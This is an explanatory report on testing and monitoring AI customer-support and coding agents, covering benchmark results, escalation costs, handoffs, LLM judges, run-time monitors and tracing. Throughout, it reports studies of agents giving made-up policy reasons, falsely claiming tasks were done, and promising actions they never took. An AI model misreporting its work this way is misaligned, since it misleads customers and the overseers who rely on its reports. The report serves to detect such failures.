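The best models have now almost solved the phone tasks, with two scoring 99.1% on Artificial Analysis' independent leaderboard, *τ²-Bench Telecom*. For the other two areas, *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses several models from 2026 as a baseline for its own method. In a newer and harder test, reported on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard, the agent must search a large, unstructured collection of bank documents for the relevant rules before it acts.

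| Test | High scores among recent models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, phone support | 99.1% (JT-35B-Flash, GLM-5.2) | Artificial Analysis |
| τ²-bench, airline | 90.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash) | Deng and colleagues |
| τ²-bench, retail | 85.0% (Gemini 3.7 Flash), 80.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5) | Deng and colleagues |
| τ³-bench, banking | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max), 50.7% (Grok 4.6) | Artificial Analysis |

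The retail and airline scores are hard to compare with older ones. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a training method, reports that the benchmark's latest release corrects more than 75 tasks in these two areas. The simulated customer also makes errors. Barres and colleagues found that its error rate was 40% in the older retail tasks and 16% in phone support, with critical error rates of 12% and 6%. Some failures counted against an agent may therefore come from the simulated customer.

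The gap between 99% and 51% suggests that agents are much better at following a policy they are given than at finding the right one, though the banking tasks may be harder in other ways too. Chains often depend on finding the right policy. They also divide information among agents, while τ²-bench tests one agent that reads the whole policy and the whole conversation. In the duplicate-charge example, the policy agent saw only the cancellation policy and not the customer's message, so a chain built from models with excellent τ²-bench scores could still refuse that refund.

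Accuracy also leaves out differences that customers notice. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that some models take nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy on the newer version, and that some lower-scoring models are more consistent when they repeat a task.

Phone calls add the risk that an agent mishears the request or talks over the customer. In *τ-Voice*, a spoken version of the benchmark, voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clear audio, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in text. Barres wrote in May 2026 that newer voice agents had closed most of the gap to text models that answer without a separate reasoning phase. An intake agent that works from a call may still produce a worse record of the request than one that works from an email.

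### Successes that break the rules

Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the policy doesn't allow. The agent refuses but gives a made-up reason. The database ends up in the expected state, so a test based on that state passes, even though the customer received false information.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success: the agent reaches the correct final state but breaks the required procedure on the way. (False success, the subject of *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), is the reverse, because the agent claims to have done a task that the system's state shows it didn't do.) They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task of the original τ-bench. GPT-5, as an LLM judge, then checked each run for six things:

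- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it had really done what it claimed to have done
- whether it reported data from its tools correctly
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions.

A success counted as corrupt if the run failed any one of these.

| Model and area | Success by the benchmark's rules | Success without violations | Corrupt share of successes |
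|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral beat Kimi on the retail tasks by the benchmark's own rules but did worse than Kimi after Cao and colleagues removed successes that involved violations. Counting violations as failures also lowered GPT-5's reliability. It solved 58% of retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% without a violation in any of them.

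In the airline tasks, false statements about policy made up 26% to 48% of the violations, depending on the model. Mistral also often got facts wrong, for example by miscalculating refunds or inventing flight details. After the customer had confirmed an action, GPT-5 repeatedly promised to do it and then didn't call the tool. The benchmark may have caused some of these failures, since the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed the action, which left the agent no chance to carry it out.

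Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94–95% of them, which is good evidence that most of the violations were real. But they didn't read the remaining successes in the same way, so any violations that GPT-5 missed, including its own, would raise the true share. The 27–78% figure also doesn't account for how serious each violation was, and a support manager would worry much more about an unauthorised refund than about one unanswered question. The three models have since had successors, and Rabanser and colleagues found in their study of reliability that newer models break τ-bench's airline rules less often. The exact shares are probably out of date, but a test that checks only the final state would still miss violations of this kind.

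In a chain of agents, a false statement can do harm even if the current case ends correctly. If one agent correctly refuses a refund but records a made-up reason in the ticket, the next agent may apply that reason to a customer who is entitled to a refund.

### When to escalate

An agent that decides whether to escalate can keep a case it will get wrong or transfer one it would have handled correctly. The sensible threshold for escalating depends on how serious each mistake is.

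Let p be the chance that the agent's solution is correct. Let M be the cost of a missed escalation, such as a wrongly refused refund and the complaint that follows, and N the cost of a needless one, mostly staff time and the customer's wait. If human staff would resolve the case correctly, the agent should escalate when

(1 − p) × M > p × N, which is the same as p < M / (M + N).

Suppose a needless escalation costs $5 and a missed one costs $45. An agent should then keep a case only if it is more than 90% sure (45/50) that the case doesn't need escalation. An agent that is 80% sure should escalate, because keeping the case has an expected cost of $9 and transferring it only $4. An agent that is 95% sure should keep the case, since keeping it has an expected cost of $2.25 and transferring it $4.75. If a missed escalation costs $495, the threshold rises to 99%, and the agent that is 95% sure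 should transfer the case. A company that uses one confidence threshold for every kind of ticket will therefore escalate too many cases where a missed escalation costs little, too few where it costs a lot, or both.

The calculation also assumes that p is the chance of solving the customer's actual problem. In a chain, an agent can usually estimate only the chance that its solution fits the summary it received. In the duplicate-charge case, the action agent could be 99% sure that the customer isn't entitled to a refund for cancelling after 20 days. It could be right about that and still make the wrong decision about the refund.

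In a hypothetical chain with the same costs and the same 90% threshold, the intake agent summarizes 90% of cases correctly. The later agents solve 97% of cases with a correct summary but only 5%, by luck, with a wrong one. Because they judge by the summary alone, they are 97% confident in every case and never escalate. But the chain solves only 87.8% of cases (0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.05), which is below the threshold. When the summary is wrong, a missed escalation costs the company an average of $42.75.

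Better calibration wouldn't fix this. If the company adjusted the agents' confidence to match the final outcomes, the agents would report 87.8% on every case and escalate all of them, including the large majority they would have handled correctly. To separate those cases from the ones the agents would get wrong, the chain needs information that isn't in the summary, such as the original message, the list of payments or a record of how unsure the intake agent was about the category.

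A person who receives the case may not be able to correct the mistake either. If a support employee reads only that the customer wants a refund for a late cancellation, they may confirm the refusal, and the company will have paid for an escalation that didn't correct the error.

### Late and needless escalation in practice

Nubank's agent transfers a conversation to a person when its confidence is low, when the request falls outside its routines, or when it can't retrieve the data it needs. These triggers are sensible for a single agent with access to the conversation and the customer's account, but none of them would help in the duplicate-charge case. A routine for cancellations exists, the lookup of the purchase date succeeds, and confidence is high because the answer fits the summary.

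Later versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent also looked for signs of frustration and offered to escalate early. This may identify a customer who protests a wrong answer, but not one who politely accepts it or gives up. When Ng and colleagues varied the customer's style in ServiceBench, agents often failed to take the initiative with passive customers, and very aggressive customers could push them into giving too much. If escalation depends on how upset someone sounds, customers who complain quietly may get less help with the same problem.

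Agents often escalate needlessly simply because they lack the means to act. The first version of the card-delivery agent could only search the bank's help articles and transfer customers to staff. Later versions could track a delivery and reissue a card, so the most common solution no longer required a person. Gupta and colleagues tested ten later versions against the first and report that offline test scores correlated strongly with satisfaction among real customers. They also compared agents for four other kinds of request with earlier or control versions.

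| Agent | Satisfaction compared with human experts | Change in satisfaction | Change in self-service rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | −1.1 | +38.3 | +4.8 |
| Product explanations | −6.2 | +12.3 | −1.5 |
| Credit limit | −7.1 | +4.5 | +7.5 |
| Card delivery | −10 | +37 | +29 |
| Debt management | −23.6 | +40 | +2.9 |

All figures are in percentage points. Satisfaction is a transactional net promoter score, which measures how willing customers are, right after a support contact, to recommend the service. The self-service rate is the share of requests resolved without escalation to a person. Gupta and colleagues attribute the small fall for product explanations to temporary failures of the language model.

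This is some of the strongest public evidence on support agents because it comes from real customers at a bank with more than 100 million users. It shows that better tools and instructions can both raise satisfaction and reduce escalation. Gupta and colleagues point out that these goals normally conflict, because a company can raise satisfaction by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers to human agents, which reduces self-service.

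The same trade-off complicates the comparison with human experts. If the agent keeps the easier cases and transfers the hard ones, the human experts are scored on harder cases. A gap of 1.1 points for card management doesn't mean the agent would do almost as well on the cases staff receive.

The results also don't include how often an agent kept a case it should have transferred. A survey right after the conversation can't measure this well, because a customer may be satisfied with a promise that later proves false. The self-service rate has a similar weakness if a company counts every case that stayed with the agent as resolved. The customer with the duplicate charge would raise that rate unless she came back and the company linked her second message to the first. Because each of Nubank's agents works alone, we can't use the results to estimate how much a chain of five would lose.

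### Transfers with half-finished actions

Whoever takes over a case needs to know what the customer wanted, what the records show, which actions the agent has taken and whether they worked. The last two are especially easy to lose when a transfer happens in the middle of an action. Suppose the streaming service discovers its mistake, and the action agent sends the refund for the duplicate charge. The payment system doesn't respond in time, so the agent escalates. If the agent leaves the refund out of its note, a support employee may send it again. If the agent writes only "refund sent", the employee may close the case even if the payment failed.

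Nubank reduces the risk of duplicate actions by making its action tools idempotent, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. A language model may call a tool again when a result is unclear. The protection works only if the system recognises the second request as a repeat, so a person who issues a credit by another route could still pay the customer twice. Idempotency also doesn't help when everyone forgets a step.

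Deng and colleagues address both problems in *Do Not Restart*. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay an outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The agent picks an invoice, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through. A second model takes over before the receipt is sent. It mustn't pay again or switch to another invoice, and it can't report success until it has sent the receipt. Giving it a full transcript of the earlier work doesn't guarantee that it will do exactly what remains.

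Their method starts by listing what the first model has already settled and what is still open, based on the user's request, the history and the tools' confirmations. This list is completed before the second model proposes anything, so a step can't disappear just because the second model leaves it out of its plan. The second model then plans all the remaining work, where possible by trying it on a copy of the system. Before any real change is made, a program compares the whole plan with the list and rejects a plan that would pay twice or never send the receipt. During execution, an item counts as done only when the real system confirms it.

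Deng and colleagues tested each part separately, with GPT-5.5 taking over from the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows the share of τ²-bench tasks solved.

| Method | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini alone | 65.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.5 takes over directly | 67.5% | 67.2% |
| With the list of settled and open items | 70.0% | 69.2% |
| With the list and a complete plan | 69.5% | 74.4% |
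| With the list, a complete plan and checks | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 75.0% | 88.0% |

Having the stronger model take over directly hardly helped, which fits the losses Ganz and colleagues found when a strong coding model took over from a cheap one. The list alone also made little difference. Most of the gain came when a program checked the complete plan against the list and confirmed the results. For a support team, this suggests that an accurate record of past actions isn't enough if nobody compares the next steps with it.

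The retail result is harder to interpret than the airline one. With the full method, GPT-5.5 took over in only 20% of the retail tasks, compared with 80% of the airline tasks. For those takeovers alone to explain the 15-point gain over GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 would have had to turn about three quarters of them from failures into successes. That is possible, but some of the gain may come from variation in the first model's runs.

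The list can be incomplete. In an audit, it contained 62 of the 68 changes that the tasks still required. The requests implied the other six without naming the item concerned. Later checks stopped four of those cases, and in the other two the agent reported success on unfinished work. Only 2 of the 43 plans that the checks rejected would have been acceptable.

The method also relies on confirmations from tools, and Deng and colleagues note that these don't cover everything people say in a conversation. This is a serious limit in customer support, where an agent may promise a callback or a credit without calling any tool. Whoever takes over the case would then find no open action, even though the customer is still waiting for what was promised.

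## Why monitoring single requests misses these failures

Monitoring single requests reveals provider outages and tool timeouts within minutes, but it reveals much less when every call succeeds and the final result is still wrong. Companies have long monitored software this way, and the same tools work for agents with little change. They record whether each call to a model or tool succeeded, how long it took and what it cost.

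### What each signal would read

Per-request monitoring usually relies on some mix of five signals. The table shows the likely reading of each for the customer who paid twice for her music subscription and was denied a refund under the 14-day cancellation rule.

| Signal | What it records | Likely reading in the duplicate-charge case |
|---|---|---|
| Error codes | Whether a model or tool call completed | Success on every call, including the lookup of the purchase date |
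| Latency | How long each call took | Normal |
| Cost | Tokens and tool fees per call | Normal or slightly low, since no agent opened the list of payments |
| Format validity | Whether an output has the expected fields and permitted values | Valid, since "cancellation" is a permitted category and a refusal is a permitted decision |
| Quality score | A grade for one output, often from an LLM judge that also sees the stage's input | High for the policy, action and reply agents, uncertain for the intake agent |

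Only the quality score might reveal the problem, and mainly at the first stage. A judge comparing the intake agent's summary with the customer's message could notice that the summary leaves out "billed me twice". It could also pass the summary, because the customer did write "cancel" and ask for her money back.

Basic automatic checks can miss many defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand over several messages. An automatic gate failed a test conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In an earlier set of 381, it failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded.

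The system also had an LLM judge that scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described trouble with the shopping cart or order confirmation. The judge had no category for either, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Anyone watching the scores would have seen what looked like a problem with the agent's tone, and the gate did not use the scores at all.

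Zhang and colleagues conclude that judges tend to miss defects that span several messages. But the judge often did comment on such defects, and their own notes suggest that the way scores were connected to alarms was at least as much to blame. All three work at the company Lumivate, and a program generated the customers' side of the conversations. Other companies may connect scores to alarms more sensibly, but a score can still reveal only the kinds of problem it has a category for.

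### Faithful to a wrong input

Suppose a company fixes all this and gives each stage a perfect test. A fair test checks whether a stage's output is right for the input it received, because an agent shouldn't be faulted for lacking information it was never given. In the duplicate-charge case, the policy, action and reply agents all pass because each responded correctly to an input describing a late cancellation, but the customer is still owed a refund.

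The argument applies beyond this example. Let x₀ be the customer's message and x₁ to x₅ the outputs of the five stages. The test of stage i compares xᵢ with xᵢ₋₁. If x₁ misrepresents x₀ and the later agents work correctly, their tests return the same results as they would for a customer who wanted to cancel after 20 days. Passes at the four later stages are therefore no evidence that x₁ was right. Making the later agents more reliable doesn't help, because it makes them more likely to follow the wrong category.

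A later agent or a test can break the pattern by checking information outside the agent's input, such as the original message or the list of payments. But a company that designs each stage's test around that stage's own task has no particular reason to include that information in the test.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows a closely related limit in a simulated refund desk. A script produced 100 correct runs, and Mohammadi then made 300 versions with one planted fault each, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. In 200 of them, the final reply to the customer was unchanged. An LLM judge that was given only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

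Those rates don't show that the judge detected the failures, because it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. It received the same text in both cases, so it had little basis for telling them apart. A company that tests its quality scores only on known failures could wrongly conclude that its monitoring catches as many as three quarters of them. Mohammadi recommends pairing each faulty run with its correct original and subtracting the flag rate for the correct runs from the rate for the faulty ones.

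### How 3% becomes 0.6%

Even a test that recognises every seed error can make a serious problem look small if it reports errors per request. Suppose a chain handles 10,000 cases, each of its five stages makes one request per case, and 3% of cases contain one seed error that spoils the outcome. The company gets 300 cases wrong, but only 300 of its 50,000 requests contain a seed error, so the error rate per request is 0.6%. If each stage makes two requests per case, the rate falls to 0.3%, although the company still gets 300 cases wrong.

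The rate would be higher if the monitoring also counted the requests that build on a mistake. If every seed error happens at intake, all 1,500 requests in the 300 wrong cases are affected, which brings the rate back to 3%. If the errors start equally often at each stage, each one affects three requests on average, for a rate of 1.8%. But fair tests pass the later requests, so the dashboard stays at 0.6%.

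The same dilution hides changes in the error rate. If a new version of the intake agent doubles the number of seed errors, the share of wrong cases rises from 3% to 6%, while the error rate per request rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. An alarm set at 2% of requests would not go off at either rate.

Realistic tests also miss some errors and raise false alarms. Suppose an LLM judge flags 80% of the requests with seed errors and 2% of all others. It then flags 240 requests with seed errors and 994 without, so about four in five of its alarms are false.

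A company can avoid the dilution by reporting each stage's error rate separately. If all the seed errors happen at intake, 300 of 10,000 intake requests, or 3%, are wrong. This helps only if that stage's test can detect the mistake.

Reviewers can also read whole cases without reading more requests. A reviewer who reads 500 random requests can expect to come across three seed errors, while one who reads 100 complete cases, also 500 requests, can expect to come across three wrong cases. The second reviewer has the advantage of seeing the refusal next to the complaint about being billed twice.

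### When the whole transcript isn't enough

Since single outputs reveal so little, a judge could read the entire transcript instead. Laksh Advani tested this way of detecting false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated her reservation and refunded $686 to her card, but the database has no record of it.

Advani used 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models; 1,730 of the runs had failed. A program searched the final message of each failed run for claims of completion, such as "has been processed", and admissions of failure, such as "I cannot". A person labelled 200 of these runs, and the labels matched the program's on 91.5%.

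The second source was AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. All 1,879 AppWorld runs in the study failed.

| Setting | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
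| τ²-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| τ²-bench, phone support (telecom) | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | – |

These percentages are shares of failures. About 6% of all τ²-bench runs were false successes. The AppWorld share leaves out runs in which the agent stopped without reporting a result. It also leaves out two of the four agent designs because they reported success every time they finished. The AppWorld agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so 75.8% is a poor guide to current agents. Among the newer models on τ²-bench, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

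The figure for phone support may be low because the simulated customer can check whether the phone works, so a false claim wouldn't last long. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since phone support is the only area that works this way and it produced just 15 false successes.

#### Judges and classifiers

Advani measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). On τ²-bench, this is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

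Five models served as judges, each with five different prompts. The highest score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the task's specification, including the list of expected actions, didn't help. The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence of success, because they rated agents that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success.

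On AppWorld, the judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps and had to tell false successes from admitted failures. The best score was 0.54. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27 when it was also reminded that read-only calls can't change anything. A score that far below 0.5 means it usually ranked the two kinds of run in the wrong order.

Simple text classifiers did much better. They learn from labelled examples how the frequency of words and word pairs, or of calls in AppWorld, relates to false success. On tasks that weren't in their training data, they scored about 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld.

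These scores probably overstate how well the classifiers detect false successes. On τ²-bench, every false success contains a completion phrase by definition, while Advani didn't select the real successes for their wording. A classifier can use that difference to score higher without detecting whether the action took place. Advani found that removing the 30 most important terms hardly changed the result, and that a classifier still worked without the closing message. These results weaken the objection, but the fairest test would compare false and real successes that make the same claims. On AppWorld, the classifier separated agents that wrongly reported success from agents that reported failure, which a company could do by reading the agent's report.

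Another comparison in the study is misleading. When Advani flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found only 13%. But the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's, so flagging 10% of the judge's runs couldn't have caught more than about 22% of them. The AUROC gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is better evidence because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes.

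The classifiers also need retraining for each kind of work. When Advani trained one on airline cases and tested it on retail cases, or the reverse, the score fell to about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new area brought the simplest classifier's score back up to 0.83.

Half of the runs that the classifier flagged at the 10% setting had actually succeeded. The classifier can help a company decide which cases to examine, but a reviewer still has to open the reservation or payment record. Even a full transcript is not enough without the real state of the system, because the transcript contains only what the agent wrote and what its tools returned.

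In the duplicate-charge case, the reply agent told the customer that the company had refused her refund, and the payment system's records would show no refund. A program that compared the agent's claims with the system's state would therefore find no contradiction. To catch the error, it would also have to check the list of payments, because the customer had complained about a duplicate charge.

#### Newer tests of judges

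The newest of Advani's judges, Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old, and newer versions exist. No published study appears to have repeated the test with current models, but other recent experiments show which failures judges can find.

The most favourable result comes from Mohammadi's refund desk, where the same model saw every step and was told to check each one against the written procedure. It flagged all 200 faults that had left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs, though with so few correct runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. The model caught fewer of these faults when it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply.

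This is consistent with Advani's result, because the correct runs followed a fixed script of six steps and each of these faults left a visible trace in the steps. The judge did badly when the fault was in the reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge caught one of the four every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. An invented promise is close to a false success, because the agent tells the customer something that the record doesn't support. The judge was a small local model, Qwen2.5 14B, and a larger one might do better. An even smaller model flagged every correct run.

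Checking the system's state can't replace reading the transcript either, because it misses corrupt successes, where a faulty run still reaches the right outcome. In 175 of Mohammadi's 300 faulty runs, the desk paid the right refund or correctly escalated the case.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a similar split for web agents. Language models judged 292 runs without access to the websites' databases. They were much better at detecting when an agent repeated itself (F1 scores of 84–90%) than at detecting unintended side effects (27–34%). Only 19 of the runs had side effects, so those scores are imprecise. But the difference makes sense, because repetition is visible in the list of actions and a side effect may appear only on a page that nobody opened.

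*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges accepted tasks an agent had only partly completed and rejected completed tasks when the change wasn't visible on the phone's screen.

### Warnings during a run

A judge that checks a run only after it ends can't stop a wrong refund or a bad merge. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that many agent failures are visible only in the trajectory, and that developers who inspect trajectories rarely turn what they find into automatic tests. Several research groups have built monitors that check a trajectory during the run and raise an alarm before it ends.

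*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on finished runs labeled only as successes or failures. After every step, the network estimates the risk that the run will fail. The researchers set the threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger an alarm.

In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used visible signs of trouble in web agents, such as repeated clicks, loops and error messages. They also asked the agent ten times what it would do next and measured how much the answers varied.

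In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to stop a run by a team of agents at its decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run.

| Monitor | Tasks | Failed runs caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Customer support (τ²-bench) | 86–99.7% | 11–13% |
| Huang and colleagues | Web tasks | 51–66% | 7–9% |
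| Pan and colleagues, strict threshold | Web tasks | About 20% | 5% |
| Pan and colleagues, loose threshold | Web tasks | About 43% | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues, trained model | Coding, maths and research by teams of agents | 59.5% (exact step) | 2.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Coding, maths and research by teams of agents | 54.0% (exact step) | 43.2% |

The version with the highest detection rate in the table also gave the shortest warning. It caught 99.7% of failed support runs but predicted failure only three steps ahead, and its alarm came on average with about a sixth of the run left. Another version, designed to predict failure at any distance, caught 88%, with more than half of the run left on average.

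Huang and colleagues tested only on tasks that also appeared in other runs in the training data. For web tasks, Pan, Shen and colleagues used different tasks for training and testing. They counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came at or after the first critical error that the agent never corrected. Their much lower rates may be closer to what a company would get on unfamiliar cases, though the two studies used different agents and websites.

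How researchers label the training data also affects the rate of false alarms. If a run fails at step 12, its first 11 steps may have been good. When Pan, Shen and colleagues labelled every step of a failed run as failing, their monitors would have stopped 87–93% of successful runs at a standard threshold. When they labelled only the steps from the critical error onwards, the share fell to about 28%.

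DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 43.2% false-alarm rate shows how false alarms add up when a judge gives a verdict at every step. An independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each step would reach 43% after 11 steps. The trained model's rate of 2.4% may be higher in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed successful runs with any invalid tool call or sign of drift. Real runs often contain small mistakes that agents correct themselves, and these may set off more alarms.

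False alarms also matter more when failures are rare. About a third of the τ²-bench runs failed, but only 300 of the 10,000 cases in the chain are wrong. In that chain, a monitor that catches 88% of failures and stops 11% of good runs would stop 264 wrong cases and 1,067 good ones. About four in five interruptions would be unnecessary, the same proportion as for the LLM judge of single requests in the earlier calculation. The monitor would catch slightly more errors than the judge, and it might catch them in time.

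It would probably miss the duplicate charge, however. Most of these monitors are trained to detect struggling agents, and none of the agents in that case struggled. Their steps were the same as in a correctly refused late cancellation. To detect the error, a monitor would also need the customer's first message, in which she reported two payments that no agent looked at.

Checking runs against written rules about the order of actions can uncover problems that don't show up in error codes or outcomes. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail runs against five such rules, for example that an agent may cancel an order only while it is pending, and found violations in 21 runs. In five of these, the tools had accepted every call, so the error codes would not have shown a problem.

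### Would outcome metrics be enough?

A company could count reopened tickets, complaints and reverted code changes instead of judging its agents' outputs. These metrics have an advantage over most of the monitors above because they come from customers and developers, who don't depend on the agents' version of events. The customer can see both payments on her statement whatever the intake agent wrote, and if she complains again, the company learns of a failure it may never have thought to test for.

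Reopened tickets and complaints, like revert rates, count only the problems that someone notices and acts on. A customer who gives up doesn't reopen her ticket, and nobody complains about a damaged handoff if a cautious agent compensated for it.

Even when people do complain, a rise in errors is hard to detect at first. Suppose a company handles 10,000 cases a month, and customers reopen 20% of the wrong cases and, for other reasons, 2% of the correct ones. If 300 cases are wrong, customers reopen 254 cases in total. If 600 are wrong, they reopen 308. Over a month, that difference is large enough to distinguish from chance. Over a week, the totals are about 64 and 77, and the difference could easily be ordinary variation. By the time the company can be confident that errors have increased, it may have mishandled several hundred more cases.

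This calculation also assumes that customers complain promptly. Our customer might not check her card statement again for a month. In the login case from the code review section, the first complaint might come long after the merge.

Even after the complaint arrives, it doesn't show where the chain went wrong, because the reopened ticket covers the whole case and five agents worked on it. The manager sees a customer disputing a refused refund and would naturally suspect the action agent, which refused it, and the 14-day rule. The company might relax the rule or rewrite the action agent's instructions, but neither change would stop the intake agent from filing the next double charge as a cancellation.

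## Recording the whole run and finding the faulty step

The manager could trace the refused refund to intake only by seeing what each agent received and passed on. A company that stores all of this text may still miss the error if its logs don't link the intake request to the refusal two stages later.

### What a trace needs to contain

The table lists the fields that let someone follow an error from stage to stage. A write is any action that changes data in a system, such as a refund or a merge.

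| Field | Contents | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | One number that travels with the case across every handoff | Nobody can collect the steps of one case |
| Parent step | The earlier step or steps whose output this step used | The order of events is clear, but not which agent relied on which |
| Exact input | Everything the agent received, including instructions, retrieved documents and earlier messages | Nobody can tell whether the agent misread a fact or never had it |
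| Output | Everything the agent produced | The next agent's input has no visible origin |
| Tool calls | The arguments the agent sent and the results it got back | An empty search looks the same as a search nobody made |
| Versions | The exact model, prompt and settings | Engineers can't repeat the step or connect new errors with a change |
| State before and after each write | The affected record, read from the system itself | A false claim of success looks like a true one |
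| Human decisions | Who decided, what they saw and what they chose | A ten-second approval looks like a careful one |

Recording each agent's exact input is useful even though much of it is another agent's output, because the software between agents may shorten the history, lose an attachment or add a document from a search. Engineers can't reliably reconstruct the input from earlier outputs, and if they tried, they would miss what was lost at the handoff.

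The run identifier is easy to lose when a case passes through a queue, a ticket or a pull request, because the next program often starts a new request with its own identifier. A customer who writes again about a closed ticket also starts a new run, so the new trace should include the old run's identifier.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded many of these fields without changing the agents. They placed a small program between the agents and the language model to log every request and response. The log contains exactly what the model received, but it includes a tool's work only where that work appears in a request or response, so it would miss a merge by an ordinary program. The state before and after a write has to come from the system that holds the data.

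### Reading a trace backwards

The shortened trace below shows the hypothetical login change, in which an agent removed the line that ended old sessions when a user changed their password. The trace leaves out versions and times. No person made a decision in this run.

| Step | Parents | Agent or program | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Authoring agent | User's issue about lost logins, project manager's requirement to end all sessions after a password change, existing code | Diff that moves the session checks and removes one line |
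| 2 | 1 | Description agent | Diff | "Cleanup of session code, no change in behaviour" |
| 3 | 1, 2 | Linking agent | Diff, description, search results with the user's issue below the threshold | New issue: "Combine duplicate session code" |
| 4 | 2, 3 | Assignment agent | Description, new issue, list of reviewers | General backend reviewer |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Reviewing agent | Diff, description, new issue, backend instructions | Approval, with a suggested variable name |
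| 6 | 1 | Test program | Changed code, tests that never change a password | All tests passed |
| 7 | 5, 6 | Merge program | One approval, passed tests | Merge; main branch at version 814 before and 815 after |

Suppose a customer reports weeks later that a thief stayed logged in after she changed her password. An engineer starts at step 7 and checks whether each step's input was right and whether its output followed from that input. If the input was wrong, the engineer checks the parent steps next.

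The merge program followed its rule, and the tests passed because none of them covered this case. The reviewing agent approved a diff that matched its description and issue, and the input column shows that the agent never received the project manager's requirement. It did receive the removed line, so a better reviewer might have asked about it, but the description and the issue were both misleading about the change.

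The issue, one parent of the review, leads back to step 3, where the search rejected the user's real issue, and from there to the description at step 2. The review's seed error occurred at step 2, when the description agent had the correct diff but still wrote that behaviour wouldn't change. The diff, another parent of the review, leads back to step 1, where the authoring agent had the requirement and broke it. An engineer who followed only one parent would have missed one of the two mistakes.

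Without the input column, the engineer couldn't tell whether the reviewing agent had received the requirement. The company should change the agent's instructions or model if the agent received the requirement but didn't apply it, and change the handoff if the agent never received it.

### Spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Monitoring software usually stores each operation as a span, a record with a name, start and end times, the identifiers of its trace and parent span, and further details called attributes. Spans with the same trace identifier form a tree. A span has only one parent, so a step like the review, which drew on four earlier steps, needs links to the other three.

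OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains a common format for such records so that different programs can contribute to the same trace. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each call to a model that generates a response or requests a tool call. The span's name combines the operation with the model's name. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover agents. According to TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, the agent operations include creating an agent, invoking it, planning, and executing a tool. The conventions also describe how to pass on the trace's identifier when an agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

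Both specification pages are marked "Development", so the conventions can still change. OpenTelemetry asks existing tracing tools that follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep their current format by default and offer the newest experimental version as an option. Two agents in one chain may therefore record the same fact under different names if their developers chose different tools or settings.

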